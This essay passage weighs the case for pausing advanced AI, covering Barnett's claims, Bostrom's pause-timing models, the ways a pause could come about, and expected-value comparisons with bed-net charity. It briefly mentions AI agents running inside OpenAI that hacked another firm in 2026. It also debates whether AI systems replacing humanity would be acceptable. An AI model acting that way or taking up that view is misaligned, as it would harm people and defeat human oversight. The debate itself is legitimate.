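Matthew Barnett, who writes on the economics of AI, thinks the usual case for delaying AI fails both for people alive today and for the distant future. He argues that an AI system capable of killing everyone would almost certainly be capable of transforming medicine, so delay would deprive many people of years of healthy life. He accepts that delay makes sense for someone who thinks extinction is very likely, say above 50%, but he thinks faster development is the more sensible personal choice for someone who puts the risk below 15%.

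Whether a delay is worthwhile depends on how much it would reduce the risk, not only on how high the risk is. If a year's delay cut a 15% risk by a tenth, the risk would fall by 1.5 percentage points, almost twice the break-even reduction even if AI would prevent every death. A person at Barnett's threshold could therefore favour waiting for entirely selfish reasons, but should not wait if safety research made no progress.

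On the distant future, Barnett argues that AI systems that replaced humanity could continue civilisation and spread through the galaxy, whereas an asteroid that wiped out all complex life would end civilisation on Earth. The AI systems' lives might be as valuable as ours, so he thinks a utilitarian who cares about wellbeing regardless of species should not count an AI takeover as the loss of the whole future. He agrees that it would be terrible for the people who died, but he suspects that many supporters of delay really want to preserve the human species, which is not a utilitarian aim.

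Some who replied to Barnett readily admitted that they prefer a human future. Others said that AI systems may not be conscious, or may not care about the things that make life good. Barnett answers that an AI civilisation could equally be much better than ours, and that people disagree about what makes life good.

Uncertainty about the value of an AI civilisation is a weak reason to hurry. Suppose such a civilisation is equally likely to be worthless or twice as valuable as a human one. On average it is worth the same as ours, as Barnett's argument requires. But a society that waits may learn which it would be, and can still create the AI civilisation if it would be valuable. Human extinction can't be reversed if the AI civilisation turns out to be worthless. Barnett can fairly reply that people who are old or ill now would die because of the wait.

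### When to pause, and with whom

The value of a pause depends on its timing. Bostrom argues that researchers make only moderate progress on safety before the system they fear exists. Once they have it, they can test it directly and use it to help with safety research, so he expects rapid progress for some weeks or months and then diminishing returns. His advice is "swift to harbor, slow to berth", meaning that developers should reach the capability quickly, then pause for months or a few years before deploying it fully.

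This assumes they can hold and test such a system safely. The agents that hacked another firm in 2026 were running inside OpenAI, so a system can do damage before its developer decides to release it. If that danger grows with capability, more of the waiting should come earlier.

Bostrom distinguishes three ways a pause could happen. The leading company could use its lead to take extra precautions. This needs no new authority and ends when a rival catches up, but he thinks any current lead is only a few months. A government could impose a longer pause, which might push work abroad or into the military and could outlast its purpose. An international ban could stop companies from moving elsewhere, but it would need strict enforcement and might become permanent. He is more hopeful about limited agreements. If American and Chinese projects were equally advanced, both countries could suspend large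 training runs for a fixed period, with inspectors checking that their biggest computing centres were idle.

He also warns that pausing too early might make people unwilling to pause again when it would help more. Chips and algorithms could keep improving during the pause, so AI could advance suddenly once it ended.

In their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares call for a global ban on advanced AI with no end date, because they regard disaster as almost certain. On Bostrom's basic model, if someone puts the risk at 99% and expects it to fall by a tenth each year, they should still wait only about 16 years, then launch with a risk of nearly 19%. Many people would find launching at that risk reckless, including many who care only about those alive today.

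In *full speed ahead*, Häggström calls the push for speed abhorrent in present circumstances. He directs this criticism at Bostrom's paper and at one by Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic. In Bostrom's models, older people generally have more to gain from an early launch, but Häggström, who is 58, worries that AI will kill him before he is 65. In September 2026, Amodei published an essay in favour of slowing down. A company that slows down alone gives up its lead, so the effect of any such proposal depends heavily on whether its rivals slow down too.

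### What a year would buy

Nobody knows how many deaths superintelligence would prevent, or how soon. Bostrom himself doubts that systems just short of it would quickly lower death rates, because new treatments must pass long clinical trials and then reach patients around the world. The last step can be slow even for cheap products such as bed nets, and children still die of malaria for lack of them. Discovering a cure would therefore not be enough, although superintelligence might also make poor countries rich enough to deliver it.

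Much of the medical benefit may also come from AI that poses little danger of extinction. A pause would lead to fewer deaths if it stopped developers from training more powerful general systems but let researchers keep using specialised ones to design drugs. If those tools led to effective treatments for ageing, even fewer people would die while waiting for superintelligence. Bostrom imagines that we become confident of a 90% drop in age-related decline within five years. Waiting 50 years for superintelligence would then carry no more risk of death than waiting less than ten years does now.

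Estimates of how much a year's delay would reduce the risk are no better founded. If the initial risk is 50%, the best delay in Bostrom's table is zero when the risk falls by 1% a year and 3.9 years when it falls by 50% a year, and we have no experimental evidence for which rate is closer to the truth. A year in which companies stop building but do little safety research might achieve almost nothing.

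The number of deaths caused by a delay and the reduction in existential risk both depend on whether rival companies wait too. If one company waits while the others continue, AI medicine arrives at nearly the same time, so the delay causes few deaths. But the risk hardly falls either, and it may rise if a less careful company takes the lead. If every company waits, the full loss of life and the full reduction in risk both occur. Politicians and their opponents should therefore estimate both effects for the same kind of pause, rather than taking one from a one-company pause and the other from a worldwide one.

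### Choosing for eight billion people

A company that launches a dangerous AI system may kill people who never agreed to the risk, whereas a donor who picks the wrong charity fails to save someone. Many people think killing is worse than letting die, and on that view a delay is easier to justify than the count of lives suggests. Bostrom's heart patient can at least decide whether to have the operation. When a reader raised a similar objection, Bostrom answered that the analysis can inform the choice whoever ought to make it. That is true, but it doesn't settle whether a company may make the choice for everyone.

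A delay would also help some people and harm others. A healthy 20-year-old in a rich country has less than a 0.1% chance of dying this year, so they would benefit from a year's delay that lowers the risk of extinction by 0.2 percentage points. A patient with a 10% chance of dying this year, whom AI could have cured, would lose far more than they gained. Someone who rejects aggregation may think the patient has the strongest complaint, just as the child in hospital does against AI research. But curing the patient sooner would impose an extra risk of death on 8 billion other people, whereas paying for the child's treatment would not.

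Governments have to answer to both the patient and the 20-year-old. Shulman and Thornley, in *Longtermism's Limited Role*, argue that democratic governments can't base their policy on the longtermist argument, because it would justify extreme sacrifices by the present generation for small reductions in risk. A government that strictly followed *Astronomical Waste* would let millions die while it waited for a tiny improvement in safety. But a government that counts only its living citizens can still support a delay if the delay lowers the risk enough.

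Because a delay affects everyone, the probabilities are also much larger than the donor's. A fall of 0.78 percentage points is far larger than a chance of 1 in 8 billion, so a minister can support a pause without accepting fanaticism.

The donor can usually avoid the conflict by funding safety research, which need not postpone anyone's medicine and might even shorten the wait. Paying for a campaign to pause AI, however, could delay treatments. Suppose a $10 million campaign has a 1 in 10,000 chance of bringing about a one-year worldwide pause, and the pause would lower the risk of extinction by one percentage point. In expectation, the campaign saves 8,000 people from extinction. If AI would have prevented every death during that year, the delay also causes 6,200 deaths in expectation. That leaves a gain of 1,800 lives, slightly fewer than the 2,000 that the same money would save through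 bed nets. If AI would have prevented only a tenth of those deaths, the gain is about 7,400 lives, far more than the bed nets would save.
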